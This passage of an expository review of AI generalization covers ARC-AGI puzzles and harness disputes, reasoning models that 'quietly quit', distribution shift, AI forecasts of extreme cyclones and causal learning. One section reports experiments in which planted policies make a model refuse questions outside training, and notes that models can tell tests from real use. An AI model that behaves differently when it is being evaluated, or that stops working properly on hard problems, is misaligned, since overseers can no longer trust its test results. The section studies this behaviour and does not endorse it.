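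They found a similar pattern when they trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model, on about 1,000 mathematics problems of one type. On problems about gain, accuracy rose from 70% to 82% when the training problems covered as many different sets of operations as possible. It reached only 74% with more problems for each of fewer sets, and 72% with ten solutions to each problem. On physics problems, the same three approaches raised accuracy from 68% to 77%, 74% and 70%, respectively. These results agree with Li and Webb's finding in a more realistic setting, but they come from a single model and a few narrow topics.

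None of this solved the problem of length, but adding some longer routes to the training data helped. When routes of 32 and 34 steps made up about 1% of the data, success on 30-step routes rose to nearly 90%. Adding routes of 22 and 24 steps helped little, even at 12% of the data, and adding 80-step routes made performance worse. The improvement is useful to a developer who knows how long the problems will be. But once the training data include 34-step routes, a 30-step route no longer tests whether the model can handle routes longer than those it was trained on.

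Tong and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, rewarding the model only when it produced a valid shortest route. Too much ordinary training on correct routes made the models worse, and reinforcement learning avoided this. But it never beat the best model from ordinary training on new maps or longer routes. The team suggests this is because a shortest route is almost as easy to compute as to check, so reinforcement learning has little to add. Researchers disagree about whether it can add abilities in other kinds of task.

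Extra computation at the time of use helped somewhat. The researchers had each model produce ten answers and took either the most common or the shortest. Taking the shortest raised the success rate at every length, but as the routes grew longer, the rate still fell in much the same way. With this method, the models trained with reinforcement learning only matched the ordinary models' success rate with a single answer, perhaps because their ten answers were too similar.

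### Writing out the steps

Large language models can write out intermediate steps before answering, which might let them solve problems longer than their training examples by writing more steps. *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models* (2022) pointed out that this ability would be valuable in fields such as theorem proving and programming. The number of available problems in these fields drops quickly as they get longer, so developers can't rely on having long examples.

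*Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) reported that writing out steps made harder problems easier, but that results on simple procedures were still far from near-perfect. The paper instead proposes a network that repeats the same layers, with more repetitions for longer problems. This builds in the assumption that long problems need the same steps as short ones, only more of them. It is the kind of inductive bias that helped with planetary orbits, and it suits only problems where the assumption is true.

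*RELIC* (Petty, Hu and colleagues, July 2026) tested whether language models do enough work on long problems when they are free to reason. The models received a grammar, which is a set of rules for building strings of symbols, and had to decide whether it could produce a given string. In a simplified version of the paper's example, S becomes A B, A becomes "t43 t51" and B becomes "t66 t72". This grammar can produce "t43 t51 t66 t72" but not "t51 t43 t66 t72". The test used 200 random grammars with up to 500 rules of each kind, and strings of up to 50 symbols. The models are extremely unlikely to have seen any of these grammars before.

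Computer scientists have known how to solve this problem for decades. The work in the standard methods grows with the cube of the string's length, so a string ten times as long takes about 1,000 times as much work. But the length of the models' reasoning peaked early, at roughly a tenth of the limit the researchers had set, and then shrank as the strings grew longer.

OpenAI's o3, the best of the eight models, was right 70.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4.1 mini scored 63.4% and o4-mini 59.2%, while full-sized GPT-4.1 and its smallest version scored about 54%. Three small open models (two versions of Google's Gemma 3 and a 7-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1) did no better than guessing. Most models handled small grammars and short strings well, but all eight did about as well as guessing on the largest grammars.

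Petty and colleagues could read the reasoning of the GPT-4.1 models. On short strings, these models often worked through the rules correctly. On longer ones, they increasingly guessed from irrelevant features such as the string's length. The researchers used GPT-5 to classify the answers as rule-based or guessed, and found that the models switched to guessing at about the same point as they began to reason less. OpenAI hides the reasoning of o3 and o4-mini, but these models also wrote less on hard problems, so the researchers infer that they too gave up on the correct method. Petty and colleagues call this "quiet quitting". It differs from the failure on the maps because these models could often describe the right method and had room to carry out more of it.

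The OpenAI tests took place in April and May 2025, and the study contains no results for later models. RELIC scores roughly tracked scores on general reasoning tests, on which models have since improved a great deal, so current models probably do better. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), from April, found that reasoning models still broke down at certain lengths, which differed from puzzle to puzzle. Models solved longer versions of the Tower of Hanoi, where discs are moved between pegs in a repeating pattern, than of puzzles about measuring water with jugs, where one arithmetic mistake spoils everything that follows. A single maximum length for a model is therefore not very informative.

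### Learning from examples in a prompt

RELIC gives a model the rules, but in many tasks a model gets only examples and has to find the rule itself. Researchers disagree about how far models can do this through in-context learning. In *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, de Wynter (2025) tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE on nine tasks, with up to 100 examples in the prompt. The tasks included checking whether a string contains "abcabb", checking whether a series of moves leads out of a maze, and calculating how much credit is left in a vending machine after several purchases. The examples used symbols and number strings where possible, so that the models couldn't rely on their knowledge of language.

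Accuracy rose with the number of examples and was usually highest with 50 to 100, far more than the handful people often consider enough. Averaged over the four models, the best result was 94% for finding "abcabb", 63% for the maze and 16% for the vending machine. The highest possible score was about 95%, because 5% of the answers were deliberately wrong. When random words replaced the written instructions, the models began badly but came close to their normal accuracy once they had enough examples, so they were evidently getting the task from the examples rather than from its description.

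de Wynter concludes that this is learning in the mathematical sense, but not a robust form of it. Similar tasks produced very different scores, and accuracy fell as the test cases became less like the examples. The fall was steepest when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. These are real weaknesses, but the standard is a demanding one. It asks a learner to succeed however the test cases differ from the examples, and no learner can do that unless its inductive bias suits the task. The conventional methods in the study, such as decision trees, also got worse on unfamiliar cases in every task where they were tried except one.

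*Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Reveal Limits of LLMs* reports a harsher result. It tested language models on learning artificial languages from examples, using languages so simple that a machine with only three internal states can recognise them. The models did worse than n-gram models, which merely count how often each symbol follows the few before it. Because the languages were chosen at random, a model gets little help from resemblance to English or computer code.

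Neither study is conclusive about current systems. De Wynter excluded reasoning models, which write long chains of steps before they answer, but expected them to do better and still be brittle. The most closely watched evidence on newer models comes from a set of visual puzzles.

### What the ARC puzzles test

The AI researcher François Chollet introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. For example, the first grid of each pair might contain a blue outline, and the second the same outline filled in with red. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Grids have up to 30 by 30 cells and ten colours, and the puzzles rely only on ideas that nearly everyone has, such as objects and basic geometry.

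Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, rather than how many it already has. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded, explains how the puzzles are meant to measure this. Every puzzle has its own rule and only a few examples of it, so a system can't rely on remembering old answers or on learning the rule from large amounts of data.

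This worked as intended for several years. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. Language models then grew enormously but made little progress on the puzzles. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) reports that the best score rose from 33% to 55.5% during that year's competition, partly because some systems trained further on each puzzle's examples before answering it. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that a preview of o3 did remarkably well soon afterwards. Leading models have since come close to a perfect score. The foundation attributes the change to models that reason before answering, and says that models without this step still did poorly in March 2026.

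ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with puzzles that take a person about five minutes instead of 30 seconds and often combine several rules. The winning entry in that year's competition scored 24%. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports higher scores for two commercial systems, which had fewer restrictions on computing. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% at $2.20 a puzzle, and a system that had Gemini 3 Pro repeatedly revise its solutions scored 54% at $30 a puzzle.

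These scores may overstate how well the models learn new rules. A developer can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them and train on the solutions that pass a check. The training data would then contain none of the test puzzles, but it may contain many that closely resemble them. The foundation believes that something like this happened, on purpose or by accident. As evidence, it cites Gemini 3's reasoning, which correctly matched numbers with ARC's colours although the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colours. This shows that the format was in the model's training data, but not how much of the score came from practice on similar puzzles.

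### Games without instructions

The foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes it as the first major change of format, from static puzzles to interactive ones that also require exploration, memory and planning. Each puzzle is a small game on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. The player can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell, but gets no explanation of the controls or the aim. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine ideas from earlier ones.

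The designers tried to make each game unlike existing video games and unlike the others in the set. They considered two games too similar if one program could solve both while being at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. They also ran a million random moves to make sure luck alone wouldn't win any level after the first.

The score depends on how many actions a player needs. About 500 members of the public tried the games, and the benchmark for each level is the median number of actions among those who completed it. The foundation says humans can solve 100% of the games, though this doesn't mean every person solved every game. OpenAI estimates from the published records that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

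| 2026 | Model | Harness | Score on the unpublished games |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Official | 0.50% |
| By July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Official | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Official | 30.16% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

The March figure is the best score at launch, taken from the April revision of *ARC-AGI-3*. The first version gave a slightly lower score. Two later models scored no better, with 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7 in ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The large rise therefore took only a few months.

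### Two scores for the same model

A harness is the software that connects a model to a task and controls what the model sees and remembers. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) criticised the benchmark's official harness for discarding the model's private reasoning after every move, leaving a record of past moves with brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. The model had to work out the game afresh at each move, with less and less of its history.

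OpenAI changed two settings so that GPT-5.6 Sol kept its reasoning from move to move and summarised old material instead of deleting it, which is called compaction. Its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote only a sixth as much. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports ARC Prize's reply that it uses the same standard set-up for everyone to keep comparisons fair. The two sides also disagreed about whether ARC Prize had used an outdated connection to OpenAI's models. The gap between Sol's 7.8% and Opus 5's 30.16% may therefore be partly due to how the models were tested.

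By September, ARC Prize was reporting both kinds of result. According to its *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the Standard harness lets a model carry forward any notes it writes. The Provider Adapter instead uses the memory features that the developer designed for the model. For Astra, these are the two features OpenAI had asked for. As described, neither gives the model any information about the games.

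The 62.7% is the better figure for comparing Astra with other companies' models, because they all play under the same conditions. But the September description of the notes differs from OpenAI's account in July. If the harness changed in between, part of the rise since March came from the harness rather than the models. The 99.9% measures what Astra can do with the memory it normally has. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared this figure with Sol's 7.8%, although the two come from different tests.

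Memory made more difference than the amount of reasoning. Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter at the lowest reasoning setting, but only 62.7% with the Standard harness at the highest. The best run with the adapter was also cheaper, at about $19,000 instead of $26,000. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* makes a similar claim for Opus 5, which had officially scored 30.16%. This is weaker evidence than ARC Prize's measurements because the developer is promoting its own harness, but it is consistent with the Astra results. The near-zero scores in spring probably understated how well the models of that time could learn.

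Better memory can't fully explain Astra's result, because Sol reached only 38.3% with the same kinds of features, and on public games that had been easier for it. Astra must also be much better at working out how a game behaves. Its notes on the Standard harness recorded where objects were, how they affected one another and which moves to make next, in a compact shorthand it invented for each game. These notes describe a world model in a fairly literal sense, whereas the orbit predictor failed to use the law of gravity. With the Provider Adapter, Astra also needed fewer actions than the human benchmark on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI systems even after the systems could finish the games.

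These results count against Felin and Sako's claim that AI has no way to go far beyond its training data, at least if an unpublished game with its own rules is far enough from that data. They could reply that it isn't, because the games are built from simple ingredients such as collisions, gravity and symmetry, so a new game is a new combination of familiar ideas. Developers may also have trained their models on many similar games, as the foundation suspects they did with the earlier puzzles. And Astra didn't have to rely on old data, since it could press a key and see what happened.

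OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* says that the model "saturates" the test. ARC Prize agrees but does not consider this proof of artificial general intelligence, meaning a system that can learn any skill a human can, just as efficiently. In the test's games, the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and every level has a definite goal. Outside them, a system may have to cope with rules that change, results that vary by chance and goals that nobody has defined.

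## Conditions that differ from those in training

People rarely use an AI system under exactly the conditions that produced its training data. This difference, called distribution shift, can mean that familiar cases appear in new proportions or that cases appear that were not in the training data.

### New proportions and new cases

A change in proportions is easy to correct for if the new proportions are known. Suppose half the messages in a spam filter's training data were spam, and the filter gives a certain message an 80% probability of being spam, or odds of 4 to 1. In an inbox where only one message in five is spam, the starting odds are 1 to 4 instead of even. Multiplying 4 to 1 by 1 to 4 gives even odds, so the right probability is now 50%. The filter needs no new examples for this, as long as spam and legitimate mail each look the way they did before. But this correction can't make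 up for a kind of message that is missing from the training data.

Often nobody knows the new proportions, and a model that did well under the old ones may have learned something too narrow. In *Beyond the Training Distribution*, Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026) measured both kinds of shift on a task small enough to list the possible cases. The model receives 1,000 pairs of numbers, such as 2 and 4 or 3 and 9, and has to write a formula that turns the first number of each pair into the second (here, x × x). The researchers generated about 7 million formulas with up to six operations, including division, sines and square roots. They mapped the formulas by structure (how the operations fit together) and by behaviour (the shape of the formula's curve).

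To vary the proportions, they trained small transformers on a million formulas each, sampled from the same collection in three ways. The table shows the share of new formulas each model got right on the first attempt.

| Training formulas spread evenly over | Test spread over behaviours | Test spread over structures | Test spread over both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviours | 30.5% | 10.6% | 9.9% |
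| Structures | 13.2% | 18.4% | 15.5% |
| Both | 18.9% | 19.5% | 19.3% |

The model trained for variety of behaviour had the highest score on its own kind of test, but its score fell by about two-thirds on the others. The tests seem similarly difficult, because the model in the bottom row did equally well on all three. A developer who tested only on the original mixture would have picked the model that copes worst with a change.

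To test the models on formulas unlike those in training, the researchers trained them on the 80% of formulas nearest the centre of each map and tested them on the outer 20%. Success stayed at 13.1% when the outer formulas had unfamiliar behaviours, but fell from 18.8% to 13.0% when they had unfamiliar structures. So the models could produce a new kind of curve if a familiar arrangement of operations could express it. Larger models did better overall but still did worse on unfamiliar structures than on familiar ones.

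Part of that gap may come from difficulty rather than novelty, since unfamiliar structures can also be longer and the study had no comparison model trained on them. Even so, the change of proportions lowered performance more than the missing cases did, which shows that models don't always do worse on cases absent from the training data than on rare ones. When the test differed from the training mixture, the formulas that the models solved were on average closer to a training example than the ones they failed. Voigt and colleagues suspect that large language models score so well on public programming tests because their training sets are so large that few problems are far from a known one. This is a conjecture, since they tested no large models and the models they did test had to answer without writing out intermediate steps.

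### How much worse a rule can get

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*, proved a limit on how badly a yes-or-no rule can do when conditions change. For any rule h that a learner could choose,

error in use(h) ≤ error in training conditions(h) + d + λ.

The error in training conditions is the share of new cases from the training distribution that the rule gets wrong. Any two rules available to the learner give different answers at some rate in training conditions and at some rate in use. The distance d is the largest gap between these two rates over all pairs of rules. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of error in training conditions and error in use that any single available rule achieves.

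The proof compares h with the best joint rule, h*. In use, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement in use exceeds their rate in training conditions by at most d. In training conditions, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Combining these bounds gives the formula.

Suppose a program has to tell cows from camels. In 95% of the training photographs, the cows are on grass and the camels are on sand, and in the other 5% the backgrounds are swapped. A rule based only on the ground is wrong for 5% of these photographs. Researchers would call the ground a shortcut, a cue that usually accompanies the right answer in the training data but has nothing to do with what makes it right. Suppose also that a rule based on the animal's shape is never wrong.

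Now someone uses the program on photographs from zoos, where the ground matches the usual pattern only half the time. The two rules disagreed on 5% of the training photographs and disagree on 50% of these. If they are the only rules available, d is 45 percentage points, and λ is zero because the shape rule makes no errors on either set. The limit for the ground rule is 5 + 45 + 0 = 50%, which is exactly its error on the zoo photographs. The limit for the shape rule is 45%, although its actual error is zero. The bound puts an upper limit on each rule's error, but which rule the program learned depends on its inductive bias.

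Developers can estimate d from unlabelled photographs, because it depends only on how often rules disagree, but estimating λ requires the right answers in the new conditions. The value of λ can be large even when the cases look identical. For example, if one person labels newsletters as spam and the filter goes to someone who enjoys them, no rule will suit both. The bound is also of little use for a large neural network, which can represent so many rules that two of them may almost never disagree in training but almost always disagree in use, making d close to 1.

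### Training data that resemble the test

Models trained on hundreds of millions of captioned web images, such as CLIP, recognise objects in sketches and paintings far better than older networks trained on photographs. A good part of CLIP's robustness comes from having seen similar images in training, since the web is full of sketches and paintings. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tested this in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* by filtering a large web collection to leave only natural photographs and training CLIP models on those. The models did much worse on drawings and other artistic renditions than models whose training data included such pictures.

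Why the model succeeds doesn't matter for sorting sketches, but it matters a great deal for predicting how the model will handle a kind of image that is not yet on the web, because its score on sketches is weak evidence of that.

Text from the web can contain test questions too. To avoid familiar questions, Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues (2026) wrote a very easy new one for *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models*: if Alice has four brothers and one sister, how many sisters does each of her brothers have? The answer is two, because Alice is also their sister. The researchers made four versions with different small numbers, sometimes mentioning the sisters first, and asked the models each one at least 30 times.

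GPT-4 was nearly always right when Alice had four brothers and one sister, and nearly always wrong when she had four sisters and one brother. Across all versions of the problem, GPT-4o was right 59% of the time, Claude 3 Opus 51% and GPT-4 48%. Most of the other models stayed below 40%, and many never gave a correct answer. The same models did well when the researchers asked how many siblings Alice has, or how many girls there are in total. The second question has the same answer as the original, so the arithmetic and the family words did not cause the errors.

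Nezhurina and colleagues published the problem in May 2024. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released the following month, solved it almost every time but did badly on an unpublished version about Alice and her brother Bob. The researchers suspect that the original problem was in the model's training data. A month is a short time for that to happen, but they showed that training on the problem can produce this pattern. When they trained a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, on examples of the original problem, its accuracy rose from near zero to near 100% on most versions of that problem, but it still failed on the version about Alice and Bob.

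Models that reason before answering did better, but not reliably. DeepSeek-R1 was right 59% of the time on a version about friends instead of siblings, although it scored 97% on MATH-500, a set of much harder mathematics problems. One smaller model derived from it scored 94% on MATH-500 and 0.3% on the friends version. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini averaged more than 70% on this version and two harder ones, and their scores varied much less when the numbers in the problem changed.

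The study used only four to six variations of each problem, included no models released in 2026, and doesn't explain why some numbers were harder than others. *The Riddle Riddle* (2026) reports a related weakness in nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They responded to how a problem looked rather than to what it required. None of them used extended reasoning, although reasoning had helped considerably with the problem about Alice's family. It is therefore still unclear how often the strongest current systems get such questions wrong when they do reason.

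### Storms stronger than any in the training data

Weather models allow a cleaner test than text models, because researchers know exactly what is in the training data and can remove a chosen kind of event. FourCastNet, an AI model from Nvidia, takes in 20 atmospheric variables on a grid covering the globe and predicts their values six hours later. It then uses that prediction as input to forecast the next six hours. Its training data come from ERA5, which reconstructs past weather by combining observations with a physics-based model.

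Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, asked whether an AI weather model could learn about the strongest cyclones from weaker ones. A "gray swan" is an event that is physically possible but so rare that the records contain no example. The researchers made five versions of the data from 1979 to 2015 and trained five copies of FourCastNet from scratch on each version. They measured a storm's strength by the air pressure at its centre, which is lower in stronger storms. They tested all the models on 20 storms from 2018 to 2023 that were roughly Category 5, the top of the hurricane scale, with central pressures below 970 hectopascals (hPa).

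| Missing from the training data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter, with all strong storms kept | About the same |
| Every sample with a tropical pressure below 988 hPa (roughly Categories 3 to 5), also a quarter | Pressure barely fell below 980 hPa |
| Such samples from the western Pacific only | Well below 970 hPa for many western Pacific storms |
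| Such samples from the North Atlantic only | Well below 970 hPa for many North Atlantic storms |

The second row rules out the possibility that the models without strong storms failed simply because they had less data.

Hurricane Lee in 2023 is an example of this failure. Its winds increased by 140 kilometres an hour in a single day, and its central pressure in ERA5 fell to about 960 hPa, according to an article by Sun and colleagues in SIAM News. The models trained on strong storms predicted a pressure below 970 hPa in almost all of their 255 forecasts, though about a day late. The models trained without strong storms predicted in every forecast that Lee would weaken at first and that its pressure would stay above 980 hPa for all five days. Their error of more than 20 hPa was enough to make a devastating hurricane look moderate, and nothing in the forecasts indicated that they were unreliable.

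The other storms followed the same pattern. When a forecast began a day before a storm reached 988 hPa, the models trained without strong storms did reasonably well until the pressure came close to that limit, and then the predicted strengthening almost stopped. When the forecast began a day after the storm had passed the limit, these models predicted that it would weaken, back towards pressures in their training data. None of their forecasts reached the lowest pressures in ERA5. A few got down to 970 hPa, but only because the calculation had become unstable and was about to fail.

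Ordinary tests did not reveal any of this. The models trained without strong storms were about as accurate as the others on global weather, on Category 1 and 2 storms, and even on the paths of the Category 5 storms. They could predict those paths because cyclones are steered by large-scale winds, which are not rare.

The training data for these models also included low pressure, in many storms below 988 hPa outside the tropics. Those examples did not help the models with tropical cyclones, because the two kinds of storm work differently. A tropical cyclone runs on the heat that water vapour releases as it condenses, and its winds rise steeply as its pressure falls. Storms at higher latitudes get their energy from temperature differences between air masses, and low pressure often occurs there with light winds.

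Examples of the right mechanism in another place did help. Models trained without strong storms from the western Pacific still predicted that all 13 storms tested there would intensify, and for three of them did about as well as models trained on the full data. They could instead have learned a separate rule for each ocean, because the inputs implicitly contain the location. Some of the remaining shortfall may be due to having fewer strong storms to learn from, since the western Pacific supplied about half of them. Whether a case is out-of-distribution therefore depends on what the model treats as similar, and a storm without precedent in the Atlantic may not be out-of-distribution if the Pacific has had dozens like it.

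Sun and colleagues also checked whether the forecasts obeyed the physics. Away from the surface, the wind circling a cyclone closely follows the equation

g × (slope of Z) = V²/r + fV,

where g is the acceleration due to gravity, Z is the height of a surface of constant pressure, V is the wind speed, r is the distance from the storm's centre and f represents the earth's rotation. The left side is the inward push from the pressure difference, and the right side is the outward force that balances it. Storms in ERA5 satisfy the equation. In the forecasts it failed within about 200 kilometres of the centre, including those of the models that had trained on everything. Like the transformer that predicted orbits without Newton's law, these models forecast strong storms fairly well without reproducing one of the main laws that govern them. Because both groups broke the law to about the same degree,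 Sun and colleagues blame the missing examples for the failure, and doubt that building in the law would be enough to fix it.

### Newer weather models and artificial storms

Sun and colleagues expect other AI weather models to have the same limitation, because they learn in the same way. But the cyclone experiment covered only FourCastNet, which they chose partly because it takes little computing power to train. Newer systems are much better at forecasting cyclones in general. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) compared three of them with the standard European forecast, which simulates the physics, on 178 storms of hurricane strength. All of these systems produce a set of possible forecasts instead of a single one. For about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that met the criteria for comparison, an AI model called FGN gave the places where the storm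 went a higher probability than the European system did.

FGN and another AI model, GenCast, still tended to underestimate the highest winds, while the physics-based forecasts came closer. Both models had trained first on ERA5, which makes cyclones too weak, and then on more accurate data. Even after the second round of training, their predicted storms were about as strong as those in ERA5, which suggests that ERA5 was still influencing the forecasts. Chalumeau and colleagues did not remove any storms from the training data, so their results do not show whether the newer models could forecast a storm stronger than any they had trained on.

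One remedy for missing examples is to create them. Giving rare storms more weight in training works only if the data already contains some. A generative AI model could generate strong storms, but Sun and colleagues point out that nobody has shown such models producing realistic extremes beyond their training data. A physics-based simulation can produce them because its equations also apply to storms that have never happened. However, this takes a lot of computing, since an ordinary simulation might have to cover thousands of years of weather before a once-in-a-thousand-years storm appeared more than a few times.

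Hassanzadeh (2026), in *Teaching AI weather models to forecast gray swan extreme events*, proposes combining a physics-based model with a fast AI model. The physics-based model runs many simulations at once, and the AI model estimates which of them are heading towards an extreme. A sampling algorithm then concentrates the physics-based model's computation on those simulations, and the resulting storms are added to the AI model's training data. Hassanzadeh reports that "just a few samples" can be enough for the retrained model to forecast such events accurately, and a press release published by Smart Cities Dive in April 2026 puts the number as low as five. Neither source gives forecast errors, so it is hard to judge how large the improvement is or whether it extends to storms stronger than the simulated ones.

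*Gray Swan Factory* (Hakim and Agrawal, 2026) starts from real storms instead. Hakim and Agrawal calculated which small changes to the initial weather would have sent Hurricane Fiona (2022) towards the east coast of the United States, where Hurricane Sandy hit in 2012. The altered storm followed a path like Sandy's, with a central pressure more than 20 hPa lower. They found similar alternatives for four other hurricanes and suggest using such storms as training data. The examples are only as realistic as the weather model that produced them. In all these methods, knowledge of unseen storms comes from outside the historical record, usually from physical laws that people worked out earlier.

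### Predicting the effects of a change

A law of physics is useful under new conditions because it describes what causes what. Records of what happened often don't show this. For example, a survey that asks 1,000 people whether they exercise and whether they are usually in a good mood can show whether the two are related, but not whether one causes the other.

| | Good mood | Low mood |
|---|---|---|
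| Exercise | 400 | 100 |
| Don't exercise | 100 | 400 |

Exercise may improve people's mood. In that case, half the people exercise for reasons unrelated to their mood, and 80% of them end up in a good mood, compared with 20% of the others. Or a good mood may make people want to exercise. Then half the people are in a good mood for reasons unrelated to exercise, and 80% of them exercise, compared with 20% of the others. Both accounts produce exactly this table, and under both, if you meet someone who exercises, there is an 80% chance that they are in a good mood.

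The two accounts make different predictions when someone intervenes. If an employer makes all its staff exercise, the first account predicts that 80% of them will be in a good mood, and the second predicts 50%, the same as before. A million more survey answers would make the percentages more precise but would not show which account is correct. An experiment that assigned people to exercise at random could show this, as could reliable outside knowledge, such as whether the exercise or the good mood came first.

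A system trained on human text has an advantage over one trained on the survey, because the text includes reports of experiments. The system can learn the results of interventions from these reports without intervening itself. It is still limited to the interventions that people have tried and described, and to what follows from them.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, proved that causal knowledge is necessary for coping with change. They consider an agent that makes a decision and receives a score based on that decision and various features of its surroundings. Interventions change some of those features, and the agent knows which intervention has taken place. Its regret is the difference between the best possible average score and its own average score. If the regret is zero under a wide enough range of interventions, an observer can use the agent's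 decisions to work out the causal structure of the surroundings, as far as it affects the score. If the regret is small but not zero, the same method gives an approximate structure.

A bet shows how an agent's decisions can reveal a causal effect. After the employer has made everyone exercise, the agent can bet that a randomly chosen employee is in a good mood, or it can take a lottery ticket that wins with probability q. An agent that always chooses the better option switches to the ticket at q = 0.8 if exercise improves mood and at q = 0.5 if it doesn't, so the switching point shows whether exercise improves mood. The proof extends this idea by mixing interventions in gradually changing proportions and finding the points at which the agent's decision changes.

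The theorem applies only when a decision affects the score directly, not by changing the surroundings, so it does not automatically extend to an agent that acts in many steps and alters its situation. It also requires good decisions under many different interventions. A system that has to handle only a few kinds of change needs only part of the causal structure, just as FourCastNet handled a change of ocean but not a change of strength. The theorem describes what a robust agent must have learned, but does not show that any particular kind of training will teach it.

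The survey example and the theorem together show a limit on learning from passive records. To be robust to every kind of intervention, a learner needs causal knowledge, which the records may not contain, however many there are. If they don't, the learner also needs experiments, reports of experiments or correct assumptions about causes. Like the no-free-lunch theorem, this limit applies to people as well.

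### Abilities that disappear outside training

A system can also fail under new conditions even when it is able to give the right answer. Developers use reinforcement learning on a selected set of tasks and expect the improvement to carry over to the tasks that users bring. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) built language models that get worse at other tasks as they improve on the training tasks. A policy here is a way of responding to prompts, and a conditional policy responds differently to different kinds of prompt.

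The researchers started with Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, and a set of easy multiple-choice science questions. Each question came in two forms that differed only in a label at the start, A or B. They then trained the model to imitate two invented characters. Alice answers questions labelled A correctly and refuses those labelled B, and Bob does the reverse. Each character starts every reply with their own name. After training, the model replied as each character about half the time.

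The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train the model on 480 questions, all labelled A, rewarding each correct answer. The model soon replied as Alice every time. Its accuracy on questions labelled A rose from 40% to 63%, close to the 65% the original model scored before any of this training. Its accuracy on the same questions labelled B fell from 40% to zero. When the researchers trained on label B instead, the model came to reply as Bob and refused every question labelled A.

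A simple formula describes the mechanism. Suppose the model follows policy i with probability w, that this policy earns an average reward r in training, and that the model as a whole earns an average reward R. Each policy has an adjustable score that determines its probability, and training changes the score at the rate

w × (r − R).

If Alice and Bob are equally likely and earn 0.6 and 0 on questions labelled A, R is 0.3. Alice's score rises at a rate of 0.15 and Bob's falls at the same rate. As training continues, the probability of every policy that earns less than the best one shrinks towards zero. The winning policy's behaviour on questions that never come up in training has no effect on this process.

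The effect also appeared in three other models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. When the researchers used no artificial labels and made one group of tasks reading exercises and the other science questions, accuracy on the group left out of training again fell to zero.

Another experiment labelled questions with years to imitate a developer who keeps a model up to date by training it on recent tasks. The model began with three policies, which were to answer questions labelled up to 2024, 2025 or 2026 and refuse any later ones. Training on questions labelled 2025 made the model follow the second policy, and further training on 2026 questions made it follow the third. Each round fixed the most recent failure, but accuracy on questions labelled 2027 stayed at zero.

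Barzdukas and colleagues planted these policies themselves, and in the year experiment they made sure that none of them would answer questions from 2027. The results prove that a model can succeed in training and fail completely elsewhere, but they don't measure how often this happens in models that nobody has set up to fail. Ordinary systems do have one ability that could lead to such failure. The researchers cite extensive evidence that leading models can distinguish artificial tests from real use, so a model could in principle behave differently in the two without any label to guide it. If it did, a low test score would not mean that the model lacked the knowledge, and a high one would not mean that users would benefit from it.

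## How a model of human text can outdo its authors

A language model can do better than any single person whose writing it was trained on, even though pretraining rewards it for predicting what those people wrote, mistakes included. It can do this without containing anything that was unknown to all of them, because each person knows only part of what the group knows.

### Copying an average and taking a vote

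*Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) defines a model as transcending its sources if it scores higher on average at a task than the best expert whose examples it learned from. In the paper's idealised set-up, every expert is equally likely to have answered any given question, and the model has so much data that it learns exactly how often each answer occurs.

If the model gives each answer as often as the experts it learned from did, it can't outdo the best of them. Suppose three doctors make the right diagnosis 70%, 50% and 30% of the time. A model that copies their mixture of answers is right 50% of the time, which is worse than the best doctor. The general proof works the same way. The model's probabilities are the average of the experts' probabilities, so its expected score is the average of their scores, which can't be higher than the best expert's score.

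A lower sampling temperature can change this. The software raises every probability to the power 1/τ, where τ is the temperature, and rescales the results so they add up to 100%. A temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures favour the most common answer, and at temperatures close to zero the model gives that answer every time, as if the experts had voted.

Suppose ten chess players face many positions, and in each one four of them find the best move. It isn't always the same four, and each player is right 40% of the time. The other six might split evenly among three bad moves, or they might all choose the same bad move. The table shows how often a model trained on all their moves would play the best move.

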